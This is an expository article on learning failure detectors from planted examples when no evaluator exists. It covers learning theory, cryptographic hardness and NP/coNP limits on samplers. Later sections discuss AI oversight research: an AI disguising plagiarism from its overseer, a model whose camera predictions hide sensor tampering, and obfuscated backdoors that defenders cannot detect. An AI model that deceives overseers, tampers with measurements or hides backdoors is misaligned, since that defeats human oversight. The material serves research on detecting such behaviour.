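# Learning a target function from samples when it cannot be queried directly

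## Examples of a function without a way to evaluate it

In machine learning, a program usually learns to recognise something from labelled examples, but for some tasks nobody can supply the labels on demand. Someone who puts a fault in a program knows it is there, but may be unable to tell whether another program contains one. The same can be true of forged documents and deceptive answers. Work on what a learner can do with such examples draws on computational learning theory, the statistics of incomplete labels and research into the oversight of AI systems.

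Code review is one example. Suppose a software team receives 10,000 program changes, and 200 of them (2%) hide a fault. The team can plant a fault in any change, but its reviewers cannot recognise faults in general. The team trains a detector on planted faults. The detector flags 80% of a fresh set of planted faults and 3% of all incoming changes, or 300 of the 10,000. The team cannot tell from these two rates whether the 300 include most of the 200 real faults or hardly any of them. Nor can it work out the figure of 200 from the changes themselves, so it would need another source, such as records of past incidents.

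### Kinds of access

The detector tries to match the target function f, which gives each input x its true label. If the change hides a fault, f(x) = 1, and if it does not, f(x) = 0. Label 1 means failure throughout, and researchers call inputs with this label positive examples. The overseer is the person, team or system that supplies the supervision and wants failures detected.

An evaluator is a procedure that returns f(x) for any input x. A sampler is a randomised procedure that outputs inputs with their correct labels, and a failure sampler outputs only failures. The team's fault-planting is a failure sampler because a planted failure has label 1 by construction. The deployment distribution is the distribution of inputs that arise in real use, here the stream of incoming changes, and the detector is ultimately judged by its errors on this distribution. Unlabelled data are inputs drawn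 from deployment whose labels are unknown. The failure rate, α, is the share of deployment inputs that are failures, which is 0.02 in the example. Bekker and Davis (2018) call it by its statistical name, the class prior, in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*.

| Access | What the learner receives | In code review | What the overseer can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries on chosen inputs | f(x) for any x it submits | A reviewer who can always tell whether a change is faulty | Every kind of error, on any inputs |
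| Random labelled examples | Pairs (x, f(x)), with x drawn from deployment | A random batch of incoming changes with a correct verdict on each | Every kind of error, on deployment inputs |
| Failures only | Inputs with f(x) = 1 | Planted faults | The share of sampled failures flagged |
| Failures plus unlabelled data | Inputs with f(x) = 1, and deployment inputs without labels | Planted faults and the 10,000 incoming changes | The share of sampled failures flagged, and the share of all inputs flagged |
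| Unlabelled data only | Deployment inputs without labels | The 10,000 incoming changes | The share of all inputs flagged |

The division between samplers and evaluators dates from the start of learning theory. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, gave the learner two routines. EXAMPLES takes no input and returns a random positive example, so it works as a failure sampler. ORACLE takes an input and returns its label. Valiant proved that three classes of logical formula are learnable, one of them without any calls to ORACLE. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, called a request to such an oracle a membership query, a term learning theorists still use.

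Being able to query a function can make it much faster to learn. Suppose each change has 1,000 yes-or-no attributes and faultiness depends on just three of them. According to Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, no known general method for learning from random labelled examples beats a brute-force search whose running time grows as n^k for k relevant attributes out of n. Here n^k is a billion. With queries, the learner can take one faulty and one sound change, switch half of the differing attributes in one of them, ask for the label, and keep whichever half contains the switch that mattered. Repeating this about ten times isolates one relevant attribute.

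Examples can also provide information that would take many queries to find. Angluin considered a target with a single positive among all 2^n binary strings of length n. In the worst case, a learner using membership queries needs 2^n − 1 of them, over a million for n = 20, whereas one positive example identifies the target. An overseer who can produce failures therefore has information that an evaluator might take very long to find, and the question is how much of the evaluator's work that information can replace.

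### Measures of success

Learning theory's standard criterion is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner knows that f belongs to some class of rules, draws labelled examples from a distribution D, and outputs a rule h. In Servedio's statement of the definition, the learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε, for x drawn from D,

and it must manage this for every distribution D and every f in the class. The error ε says how often h may be wrong. The confidence parameter δ allows for an unlucky draw of examples. With ε = 0.005 and δ = 0.05, at least 95 training runs in 100 should give a detector that errs on no more than 0.5% of changes, about 50 in 10,000. When failures are rare, ε has to be well below the failure rate to mean anything: a detector that never flags a change has an error of only 2% in the code-review example.

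For a finite class H of rules, a learner that finds a rule in agreement with all its examples needs at most

m = (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

of them. The argument is short. A rule with error above ε agrees with m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them survives is below |H|e^(−εm), and the formula gives the m at which this falls to δ. A million candidate rules, with the ε and δ above, call for about 3,360 labelled changes. Only some 67 of these would be faulty, but the overseer would need a correct verdict on every one, and the code-review team has no means of reaching it.

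Many useful classes are infinite, and for them the VC dimension, d, roughly replaces ln |H|. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, each rule in a class might plot changes by their length and the number of files they touch, draw a straight line, and flag everything on one side. Such rules can label any three points that are not on one line in all eight ways, but there is no set of four points that they can label in all sixteen ways, so d = 3. In n dimensions, rules of this kind have d = n + 1.

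A learner may see only failures, drawn from the part of the distribution where f(x) = 1, and still be judged on its mistakes over the whole distribution. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) takes this definition from earlier work. Recall is the share of failures that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-failures that it flags. If the detector catches real faults as often as planted ones, it flags 160 of the 200 real faults, a recall of 80%. The other 140 of its 300 flags then fall on the 9,800 sound changes, a false-positive rate of 1.4%. If it catches only 40 real faults, 260 flags are false and the rate is 2.7%. The team's two measurements are consistent with both cases. Bekker and Davis point out that one can calculate recall from labelled positives but cannot calculate the false-positive rate from positive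 and unlabelled data alone. If the failure rate is known and the sampled failures resemble the real ones, a simple formula gives the overall error.

Detectors often output a score and let the user choose the threshold for flagging. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random failure above a random non-failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two faulty changes score 0.9 and 0.4 and two sound ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the faulty change scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

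Total variation distance compares the examples themselves. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Suppose every fault is either an off-by-one error or a timing error, and the planted and real faults of each type are otherwise alike. If off-by-one errors make up 70% of planted faults and 40% of real ones, the distance is 0.3.

### Noisy labels, active learning and anomaly detection

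Label noise arises when the label a learner sees differs from the true one. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) distinguishes noise that flips all labels at one fixed rate, noise whose rate depends on the true class, and noise whose rate also depends on the input, since people mislabel hard or ambiguous cases more often. A reviewer who passes subtle faults as sound produces this last kind. A failure sampler gives only correct labels, but which inputs it labels can mislead the learner. Noise enters if the team treats all its unlabelled changes as sound, because 200 of the 10,000 labels then wrongly mark faulty changes as sound. Researchers often interpret learning from positive and unlabelled data as this kind of one-sided label noise.

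In active learning, the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled. Taylor (2016) describes a classifier whose training pictures leave open whether it should recognise American tanks or dim light. It can request a label for a picture of an American tank on a sunny day, and the label rules out one hypothesis. Somebody has to know the correct label, so active learning reduces how often an evaluator is needed but still requires one. Queries can also be hard to construct. Angluin noted that a system learning to recognise tumours may have difficulty generating complete simulated X-rays with the features it needs to ask an expert about.

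Anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. In code review, it would flag a strange but correct change and miss a fault written in an ordinary style, because it has no information about which differences matter. Planted faults provide some of that information. Some outlier-detection methods start from a representative sample of normal cases, which the code-review team cannot assemble because it has no way to certify that a change is sound.

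### Learning with catastrophes

The problem also arises in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their designers intend, when researchers try to rule out rare disasters. Learning with catastrophes is a model of training in which even one catastrophe is unacceptable, such as a self-driving car speeding through a residential street and hitting a pedestrian. An agent acts in a series of episodes, each producing a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of what the agent observed and did. During training, an oracle, perhaps a quality analyst, can judge whether any transcript, real or invented, is catastrophic. A transcript is catastrophic if the agent made a disastrous decision in a situation it should have been able to handle. Once the agent is deployed, there is no time to consult the oracle. The model assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment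 does.

With unlimited verdicts, a procedure trains the agent to avoid catastrophes before each episode. It runs the agent in every possible environment. If a run produces a catastrophic transcript, the procedure adds it to the training data with a reward of −1 and starts the search again. If no run does, the real episode begins. The loop must end if the agent is a competent learner, because each restart corrects a mistake the agent would have made, and a competent learner makes a limited number of these before it reaches a policy free of catastrophes.

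The search is exponentially large, so a practical version replaces it with an adversary, a second learner that acts as the environment. The adversary receives a reward of +1 for a catastrophic transcript and −1 for any other, and the real episode begins once the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, tried adversarial training on a language-generation task and built a tool to assist human adversaries. Their experiment had an oracle because people could judge the outputs.

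Suppose the overseer can produce its own catastrophic transcripts but cannot judge the ones it is given. Running the agent in an invented environment still works, since it needs no labels. Testing the resulting transcript does not work, because the overseer's examples will almost never include the same one. The learner can still train on those examples, but they show some other agent's bad decisions, so training may penalize behavior this agent would never have shown and leave its own errors uncorrected. The stopping rule also fails, because it depends on finding that none of the agent's transcripts was catastrophic, and examples of catastrophes cannot establish that. Without judgments of the agent's transcripts, the adversary has no reward to learn from. The proof that the loop ends no longer applies either, because it counted corrections of the agent's own mistakes.

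An overseer could train a detector on the supplied catastrophes and use it in place of the oracle. The adversary would then be rewarded for every alarm, including false ones, and the loop could stop while the agent still commits catastrophes that the detector misses.

### Why the oracle may be missing

A person can serve as the oracle for a weak system. A more capable system might take actions whose harm a human judge does not see, and the problem of supervising such a system well is called informed oversight. A more intelligent overseer does not solve it because, as Taylor explains, some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. For example, a program that writes novels can copy an existing book and disguise the copy with a simple rewriting scheme. A reader who compared the two books would notice the plagiarism immediately, but the overseer does not know which book to compare.

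Taylor separates this from scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems when human feedback is expensive. The difference matters for the sample sizes above, because money can buy 3,360 expensive verdicts but can't buy correct verdicts from an overseer who is unable to reach them.

Taylor also stated the problem formally in *Informed oversight* (published as jessicat, 2016). An overseer B gives a system A a reward B(y) for an output y, whose true value to the overseer is U(y). If B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, meaning that A cannot predict the estimate's errors, then A does best by producing outputs that are actually good. This condition can fail even when B is more intelligent than A, because A may have produced y through reasoning that never occurred to B.

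Training may make matters worse. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026)

 argues that optimisation pressure concentrates the mistakes of AI research agents among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that these mistakes are unlikely to resemble human ones. Both points, if right, also limit what planted faults can teach, since a programmer who plants faults will tend to plant the kind that programmers make.

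The clearest of jessicat's examples uses a one-way function O, such as SHA-256, which is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. An output string y is bad if y = O(111x) for some short string x. The overseer can make a bad string by picking x and computing O(111x). But judging someone else's string would mean finding a suitable x or showing that none exists, and if x can be 200 bits long, there are 2^200 candidates. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, this kind of gap between sampling and evaluating can be proved. A commenter on Arbital's *Informed oversight* page added that in such cases a short proof can show that an output is bad, but no short proof can show that one is good. In this example the short proof is x, which whoever made the bad string already has.

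## Why making a labelled example can be easier than labelling a given one

A reviewer who labels a code change starts with the change and has to work out whether it is faulty. Someone who plants a fault starts with the label "faulty", then picks a change and alters a line in it so that the program misbehaves.

A sampler of this kind is a procedure G that takes a label b and some random choices r, and builds an input x = G(b, r) whose true label is b. In code review, r specifies which line the programmer altered and how. An evaluator has to recover b from x alone, but anyone who also has r can verify the label by running G on b and r and checking that the output is x.

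An overseer with an evaluator can usually build a failure sampler by drawing deployment inputs until one is a failure. At a failure rate of 2%, this takes 50 draws on average. Building an evaluator from a sampler can be infeasible. Encryption provides the clearest examples, because cryptographers want anyone to be able to encrypt a message but only the key's owner to be able to read it. Some functions don't have a complete sampler either, since under standard assumptions efficient samplers miss some cases of NP-hard problems.

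### Squares modulo 77

In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali devised a scheme that encrypts one bit at a time. A toy version uses N = 77, which is 7 × 11. To encrypt a 0, the sender picks a random r that shares no factor with 77 and sends the remainder of r² on division by 77. To encrypt a 1, the sender sends 77 minus that remainder. With r = 5, this gives 25 with label 0 and 52 with label 1. Anyone who knows N can make as many labelled examples like these as they like without knowing its factors.

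Labelling a given number is easy for someone who knows the factors of 77, because a number is a square modulo 77 exactly when it is a square modulo both 7 and 11. The non-zero squares are 1, 2 and 4 modulo 7, and 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9 modulo 11.

| Number | Modulo 7 | Modulo 11 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4, a square | 3, a square | 0 |
| 52 | 3, not a square | 8, not a square | 1 |

Nobody could list the squares modulo a prime p with hundreds of digits, but raising a number to the power (p − 1)/2 modulo p shows whether it is a square. The result is 1 for a square and −1 for a non-square. For example, take 52 and p = 7. Dividing 52 by 7 leaves 3, and 3³ = 27, which is equal to −1 modulo 7, so 52 is a non-square.

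Someone who doesn't know the factors can still get partial information by computing the Jacobi symbol, using a fast method much like Euclid's algorithm for common divisors. The symbol is the product of two scores, one for each prime, where the score is +1 if the number is a square modulo that prime and −1 if it isn't. Of the 60 numbers below 77 that share no factor with it, 30 are squares modulo only one of the primes, so their symbol is −1, and the scheme never uses them. The other 30 are the 15 squares and their 15 negatives. All have symbol +1, because the squares score +1 for both primes and their negatives score −1 for both.

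With N = 77, one can try every r. When N has many hundreds of digits and its factors are unknown, nobody knows a feasible way to do noticeably better than guessing. The quadratic residuosity assumption is that no efficient method exists.

In the earlier example of bad strings made with a one-way function, only the bad strings had short proofs. Here a short proof of the correct label always exists, whichever label it is, but it is hard to find. For instance, r = 5 proves that 25 is a square and that 52 is the negative of a square.

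### From encryption to learning

Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, used the security of such schemes to derive a limit on learning. Let f be the decryption rule for one large N, so f returns the hidden bit of any ciphertext.

1. Anyone can make random labelled examples of f by encrypting random bits, and these have the same distribution as real encrypted bits.
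2. A small circuit computes f, since the owner of the key decrypts quickly. The circuit has the factors of N built into it.
3. Suppose some efficient algorithm could learn every rule that a small circuit computes, using only random labelled examples.
4. An eavesdropper could then make a training set, run the algorithm, and use the learned rule to decrypt other people's messages.
5. If the scheme is secure, no efficient eavesdropper can do this, so the algorithm in step 3 does not exist.

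The result holds whatever form the learner's rule takes, so switching to a neural network would not help. Kearns and Valiant also proved it for much simpler classes than circuits in general, including Boolean formulae, which are expressions built from AND, OR and NOT. Formulae can decrypt the ciphertext, though they seem too weak to, because each example can include the ciphertext's repeated squares. Anyone can compute these squares, and once they are supplied, decryption requires little further computation.

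Settling for a poor detector does not avoid the problem either, because even one slightly better than chance could be turned into an evaluator. Suppose a learned rule for the Goldwasser–Micali scheme were right 51% of the time. To label 52, an eavesdropper could multiply it by a random square, say 3² = 9, which gives 6 modulo 77, a random-looking ciphertext with the same label. The eavesdropper would also toss a coin to decide whether to multiply by −1, which flips the label, and would reverse the rule's guess whenever it did. Each copy made this way gives a guess that is right 51% of the time, and a majority vote over about 23,000 copies is right at least 99% of the time.

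The examples in this argument are all correctly labelled, include both labels, are unlimited in supply and come from exactly the distribution found in deployment. The learner still fails because finding the rule takes too much computation. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, constructed a family of tasks that separates the number of examples needed from the computation needed. The learner has to tell random strings from the output of a generator built on a secret N = pq. A number of examples proportional to the length of N contains enough information to identify a good rule, and anyone who knows p and q can classify the strings efficiently. Yet under the quadratic residuosity assumption, every efficient learner does little better than chance on some task in the family.

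The argument shows that the code-review team cannot assume that enough correctly labelled examples will always produce a good detector. A detector of off-by-one errors may still work, because cryptographers chose these functions for their difficulty, and ordinary faults may follow patterns that are much easier to learn. The team needs some reason to believe that they do, because being able to plant many faults does not show that ordinary faults are easy to learn.

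### When the learner can ask

The eavesdropper in step 4 can generate random labelled examples but cannot label an input chosen by the learning algorithm. It made the pair (25, 0) by starting from r = 5, and could not have found the label if it had been given only 25. The argument therefore does not rule out algorithms that use membership queries, which request the labels of chosen inputs, and some classes do become learnable with them. One such class is finite automata, which read a string one symbol at a time and have a fixed amount of memory. Kearns and Valiant showed that learning automata from random examples is as hard as breaking encryption, but a known algorithm learns them efficiently when it can also make membership queries.

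A different target function on the same 77 numbers shows how much a single query can reveal. The number 25 has four square roots modulo 77: 5, 16, 61 and 72. Only 16 is itself a square modulo 77, and the function returns that root.

Working modulo 77, a sampler can pick 4, square it to get 16, and square again to get 25, which gives the labelled example (25, 16). A learner could produce any number of such pairs itself, so it learns nothing new from receiving more. But if it can make queries, it can pick 5, square it to get 25, and ask for the label, which is 16. It now has two roots of 25 that are not negatives of each other, and it can use them to factor 77, because 16 − 5 is 11 and 16 + 5 is 21, a multiple of 7. Once it has the factors, the learner can evaluate the function itself. If labels have to be yes or no, it can get the root's seven binary digits with one query each.

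Cryptographers call this a chosen-ciphertext attack, and some encryption schemes withstand it. In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, Angluin and Kharitonov used one such scheme, by Naor and Yung, in the Kearns–Valiant argument. They concluded that no efficient algorithm can predict the labels given by Boolean formulae, or by unions or intersections of several finite automata, even if it can ask for the labels of inputs it chooses. The proof assumes that at least one of three problems is hard: recognising squares modulo a composite number, inverting the RSA encryption scheme, or factoring products of two primes that, like 7 and 11, leave remainder 3 when divided by 4.

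So lacking an evaluator hurts an overseer most on functions such as single automata, which are easy to learn with queries and hard to learn without them. For harder functions, an evaluator would still label any input, but it would not help a learner find a rule that works without the evaluator.

### The assumptions in December 2026

Nobody has proved that factoring or recognising squares is hard, and a proof for either would also show that P ≠ NP. The assumptions apply only to ordinary computers, since a large enough quantum computer could factor N by a known method. They also apply only to large N. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Stephen Weis used Anthropic's model Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors, and in September 2026 factored an 896-bit number in ten days with about 30 GPU-years of computing. Anyone willing to pay for that much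 computing can now get the labels for an N of that size.

On November 30, Anthropic published results on lattice problems, which underlie much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of experts, assessed them in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The main result is a quantum attack on certain structured lattices. Its running time grows much more slowly with lattice size than researchers had believed possible, but it would still need far more than 2^1000 operations against the current standards. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and some of its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said on December 3 that it had assessed the research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. That statement does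 not cover cryptography based on factoring or quadratic residuosity, which those standards are meant to replace.

Separate discoveries may come closer to the assumptions used here. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that on December 2 US agencies said AI companies had disclosed findings that affect some cryptography now in use but do not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the systems.

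Outsiders have tried to infer the systems from the advice that the National Security Agency (NSA) issued at the same time. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, another basis for public-key encryption, are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought, and notes that the agency did not list RSA among the methods to look for. Steven Bellovin, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), takes the continued approval of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's older guidance already specified RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits, and the agency would probably have repeated this with or without a new attack. The public evidence therefore shows no break of factoring at that size, but it is weak evidence that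 nobody has one.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that, on present evidence, the mathematical foundations of cryptography are not failing. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the paper's technical assessment agrees with the review group's. If factoring became easy, the example with squares would no longer work. The Kearns–Valiant argument could still use any other public-key scheme that remained secure, so its general conclusion would fail only if none did.

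### Three ways to lack an evaluator

In some cases no efficient evaluator exists. Bubeck and colleagues give an example based on a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that stretches n/2 random bits into n bits that no efficient algorithm can tell from truly random ones. Stretched strings get label 1 and random strings get label 0. Anyone can sample either kind, with a negligible chance that a random string is also a stretched one. A rule that separates them exists mathematically, but if the generator is secure, no efficient program computes it, so neither more examples nor a better training method can help.

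In other cases an efficient evaluator exists, but nobody has found it. For example, a short program containing the two prime factors of a large N would label every ciphertext. The person who chose the primes can write that program immediately, so the overseer may be able to get the evaluator from someone who knows how the inputs were produced. For an AI system, the necessary information might be inside the system. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, by Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, notes that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can help when an evaluator exists but no training signal leads to it. Interpretability cannot create an efficient evaluator if none exists.

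Finally, a known evaluator may require too much computation to run. In the one-way function example, trying all 2^200 candidates would eventually settle every label. Even a theoretical breakthrough can leave an overseer in this position. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of three-part logical conditions, called clauses. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time required to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with n. OpenAI had announced its own refutation a day earlier. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm still amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in a computer.

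It can be hard to tell which of these situations applies. Failing to find an evaluator is compatible with all of them except the last. For a long time, for example, a good test for prime numbers existed but nobody knew of it.

### The Fermat test and Carmichael numbers

Christiano uses prime numbers to show that a number can pass a test for two different reasons. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a random a below n and computing the remainder when a^n is divided by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always a. Most composite numbers fail within a few tries. For example, 341 = 11 × 31 passes with a = 2 but fails with a = 3, where the remainder is 168.

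Carmichael numbers are composite numbers n that satisfy a^n = a modulo n for every a. A composite n has this property when it has no repeated prime factor and p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime p dividing n. For example, 1729 = 7 × 13 × 19 qualifies because 6, 12 and 18 all divide 1728. Modulo 7, any a that is not a multiple of 7 satisfies a^6 = 1, so a^1728 = 1 and a^1729 = a. The same holds modulo 13 and 19. A prime meets the divisibility condition automatically, because its only prime factor is itself.

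Now let failure mean a composite number that passes the test. In 1939 Jack Chernick published a formula that works as a failure sampler:

n = (6k + 1)(12k + 1)(18k + 1), with all three factors prime.

Multiplying out gives n − 1 = 36k(36k² + 11k + 1). This is divisible by 6k, 12k and 18k, so every such n is a Carmichael number. Setting k = 1 gives 1729. The next value that works is k = 6, which gives 37 × 73 × 109 = 294,409.

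Someone who knew only the Fermat test and trial division could still use the formula. When k is around a billion, confirming that each factor is prime takes at most about 134,000 trial divisions. Someone given only the product would need about six billion trial divisions to find its smallest factor.

The formula also makes its outputs easy to recognise, though. Dividing n by 1,296, taking the cube root and rounding down recovers k, so a detector could recognise every number the sampler produces without being able to recognise Carmichael numbers in general. It would miss the smallest one, 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, which the formula cannot produce because 3 does not have the form 6k + 1. The formula gives only two of the 25 Carmichael numbers up to 294,409, so a detector with perfect recall on fresh samples could miss the other 23.

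Better tests have since made Carmichael numbers quick to recognise. The Miller–Rabin test, which dates from the 1970s, checks for square roots of 1 other than 1 and −1, which cannot exist modulo a prime. With n = 561 and a = 2, the remainder is 1 for 2^280 and 67 for 2^140. So 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561, and 561 must be composite. Before such tests, a person could understand exactly what a Carmichael number was and produce examples, but still have no fast way of recognising one.

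### Can distinct mechanisms always be told apart?

Christiano's interest in primes comes from a problem with AI systems that predict what sensors will show. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts the views from several cameras. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The two predictions look the same, just as primes and Carmichael numbers both pass the Fermat test. A planner's search for actions that lead to good pictures may return tampering if that is easier than guarding the diamond.

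ARC's proposed remedy is mechanistic anomaly detection, which finds the usual reason for a prediction inside the model and checks whether the same reason applies to a new input. It needs examples of normal behaviour but not of tampering. It works in every case only if something like Christiano's conjecture holds: whenever two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can produce the same output, an efficient procedure can determine which of them produced it.

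Christiano gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of the conjecture is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. In its favour, Christiano knew of no counterexample, and it would be odd for a hidden structure to affect a circuit's output without leaving a detectable sign. But a claim about all circuits would have consequences throughout mathematics, and the lack of a known counterexample is weak evidence when nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely.

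Christiano also questions how anyone would find the procedure. The Miller–Rabin test resembles the Fermat test, but there is no obvious way to derive it from the Fermat test automatically. Such a method would have to rediscover, without using any facts about numbers, something mathematicians did not know until the 1970s. A training process might therefore learn the equivalent of the Fermat test and never find the stronger one.

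The Jacobi symbol looks like a possible counterexample. It equals +1 for 25 because both scores are +1, and +1 for 52 because both are −1. For large N, nobody knows an efficient way to tell these two cases apart without the factors of N. Whether the symbol counts as a counterexample depends on the missing definition, because the usual algorithm never computes the two scores separately, and one could say that it reaches +1 by the same mechanism in both cases.

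ARC also proposed a more concrete test. An attacker trains a model with a backdoor, so that it behaves normally on clean data and differently on inputs containing a hidden trigger. A defender receives an input and has to say whether the backdoor caused the model's output. In the hardest version, the defender must commit to a method before the attacker chooses the backdoor. Christiano wrote that confidence in the defender's success would be meaningful evidence that mechanisms can be told apart.

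Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu analysed a mathematical version of this game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). The attacker must make the backdoor work for a randomly chosen trigger, and the defender sees the altered function and an input. They proved that an efficient defence exists for any efficiently PAC learnable class of functions, and that defence is easier than learning for small decision trees. But they also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. In that proof, the attacker scrambles the program so thoroughly that the defender cannot find the change.

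This counts heavily against a version of the conjecture that covers every circuit. A version limited to the circuits that ordinary training produces could still be true, since training isn't designed to scramble its results. Researchers studying measurement tampering have begun to test detectors on trained language models.

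## Which cases an efficient sampler can and cannot produce

A sampler can label all its outputs correctly and still leave out some inputs, as Chernick's formula leaves out the Carmichael number 561. The designer can often fix this. For example, a programmer who notices that the faults they plant never involve timing can start planting timing errors. But for some target functions, no fast sampler can produce every input unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

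*It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) proved this for samplers that produce both labels. The paper calls a sampler complete if it has some chance of producing every sufficiently long input, and efficient if it runs in polynomial time, so that its running time grows like a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³, rather than like 2^n. A random 3-SAT formula is easy to write down, but a sampler must also determine whether some assignment satisfies it.

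### Coin flips as proofs

A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. 3-SAT belongs to NP because a satisfying assignment proves that the formula is satisfiable. A problem belongs to coNP if every "no" has such a proof. For 3-SAT, the obvious proof of a "no" lists a violated clause for each of the 2^n assignments, and nobody knows a kind of proof that is always short. A problem is NP-hard if a fast procedure can convert every problem in NP into it. 3-SAT is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP are different classes.

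Suppose that the target function f is NP-hard and that someone has an efficient, complete sampler for it.

1. Take any input x that the sampler can output, and write down the coin flips that lead to it. An efficient sampler only has time for a polynomial number of flips, so the record is short.
2. Rerunning the sampler on this record confirms the label b, so the record is a short proof that f(x) = b.
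3. The sampler is complete, so every input has a record like this, whichever label it has. Therefore f belongs to both NP and coNP.
4. Because f is NP-hard, a fast procedure converts any 3-SAT formula into an input of f with the same answer. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the record for the converted input is a short proof of that.
5. The same conversion works for every problem in NP, so every "no" in NP has a short proof, and NP = coNP.

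The argument requires only that the record exist, even if no one can find it. If NP and coNP differ, an efficient sampler for an NP-hard problem must miss some inputs.

The first two steps also apply to an incomplete sampler. Every input it produces has a short proof of its label, so labelling its outputs is not NP-hard unless NP = coNP, as Yehuda and colleagues conclude. A learner trained on those outputs is working on an easier problem than the original. Using a slow solver to label a few examples and then altering them to produce more does not avoid this. The proof of a label is then the original example's number and the list of changes made to it, which anyone can check against a stored table of the solver's answers.

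A simple 3-SAT sampler shows how large the difference can be. To make a satisfiable formula, it picks an assignment and adds only clauses that the assignment satisfies. To make an unsatisfiable one, it picks three variables, includes all eight possible clauses on them, and adds random clauses. Each of the eight clauses rules out a different one of the eight possible settings of the three variables, so no setting remains. A detector that checks every set of three variables for such a block (161,700 sets for a formula with 100 variables) will label every output of the sampler correctly. But a random formula with 100 variables and 1,000 clauses is almost certainly unsatisfiable and almost never contains such a block, so the detector would label it satisfiable.

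### Failures that have short proofs and failures that do not

If an overseer samples only failures, it matters whether the inputs the sampler misses are failures. Say a program change is faulty if some input of limited length crashes the program within a time limit. Deciding whether a program is faulty is NP-hard, because a program can treat its input as a proposed solution to a 3-SAT formula and crash if the solution is correct. An efficient sampler can still produce every faulty program. It draws a random program and a random input, runs the program, and outputs the program if it crashes. Otherwise it outputs a fixed program known to be faulty. An efficient sampler cannot fully cover the sound programs, because a crash can show that a program is faulty but no similar test shows that it is sound.

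Suppose that a change to a login system is faulty if it locks everyone out. One accepted login proves that the system is sound, but a lock-out has no obvious short proof. The coin flips that a complete failure sampler used to produce a lock-out would be such a proof, so the argument above would again give NP = coNP. If NP and coNP differ, some lock-outs will never appear among the planted faults, however many ways of planting them the team adds. Yehuda and colleagues build on a theorem of this kind that Laura Sanchis proved in 1990.

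Completeness is also a weak requirement, since a tiny chance of producing an input is enough. Suppose the crash sampler tests programs on 200-bit inputs. When it draws a program that crashes on half of them, it keeps the program half the time, but it keeps a program that crashes on a single input only once in 2^200 tries. These rare triggers are the ones a reviewer is likely to overlook, and a complete sampler may in practice never show the learner one. Even when the chance is larger than this, the learner needs extra samples if some inputs are rarely produced.

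### Labels visible in the first bit

Yehuda and colleagues also describe a problem in which the first bit of an input almost always predicts its label when the input comes from an efficient sampler. They start from a set of strings, L₁, that efficient samplers almost never produce, with the chance shrinking as the output gets longer. Each input to the new problem is one bit followed by a tail. The label equals the first bit if the tail is outside L₁ and is the opposite bit if the tail is in L₁.

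An efficient sampler almost never produces a tail in L₁. A detector that reads only the first bit will therefore do almost perfectly on any test set from such a sampler, but it will be wrong about every input whose tail is in L₁. The full problem is at least as hard as recognising L₁, because an algorithm that solves it can also decide whether a string is in L₁ once a 0 is put in front of the string.

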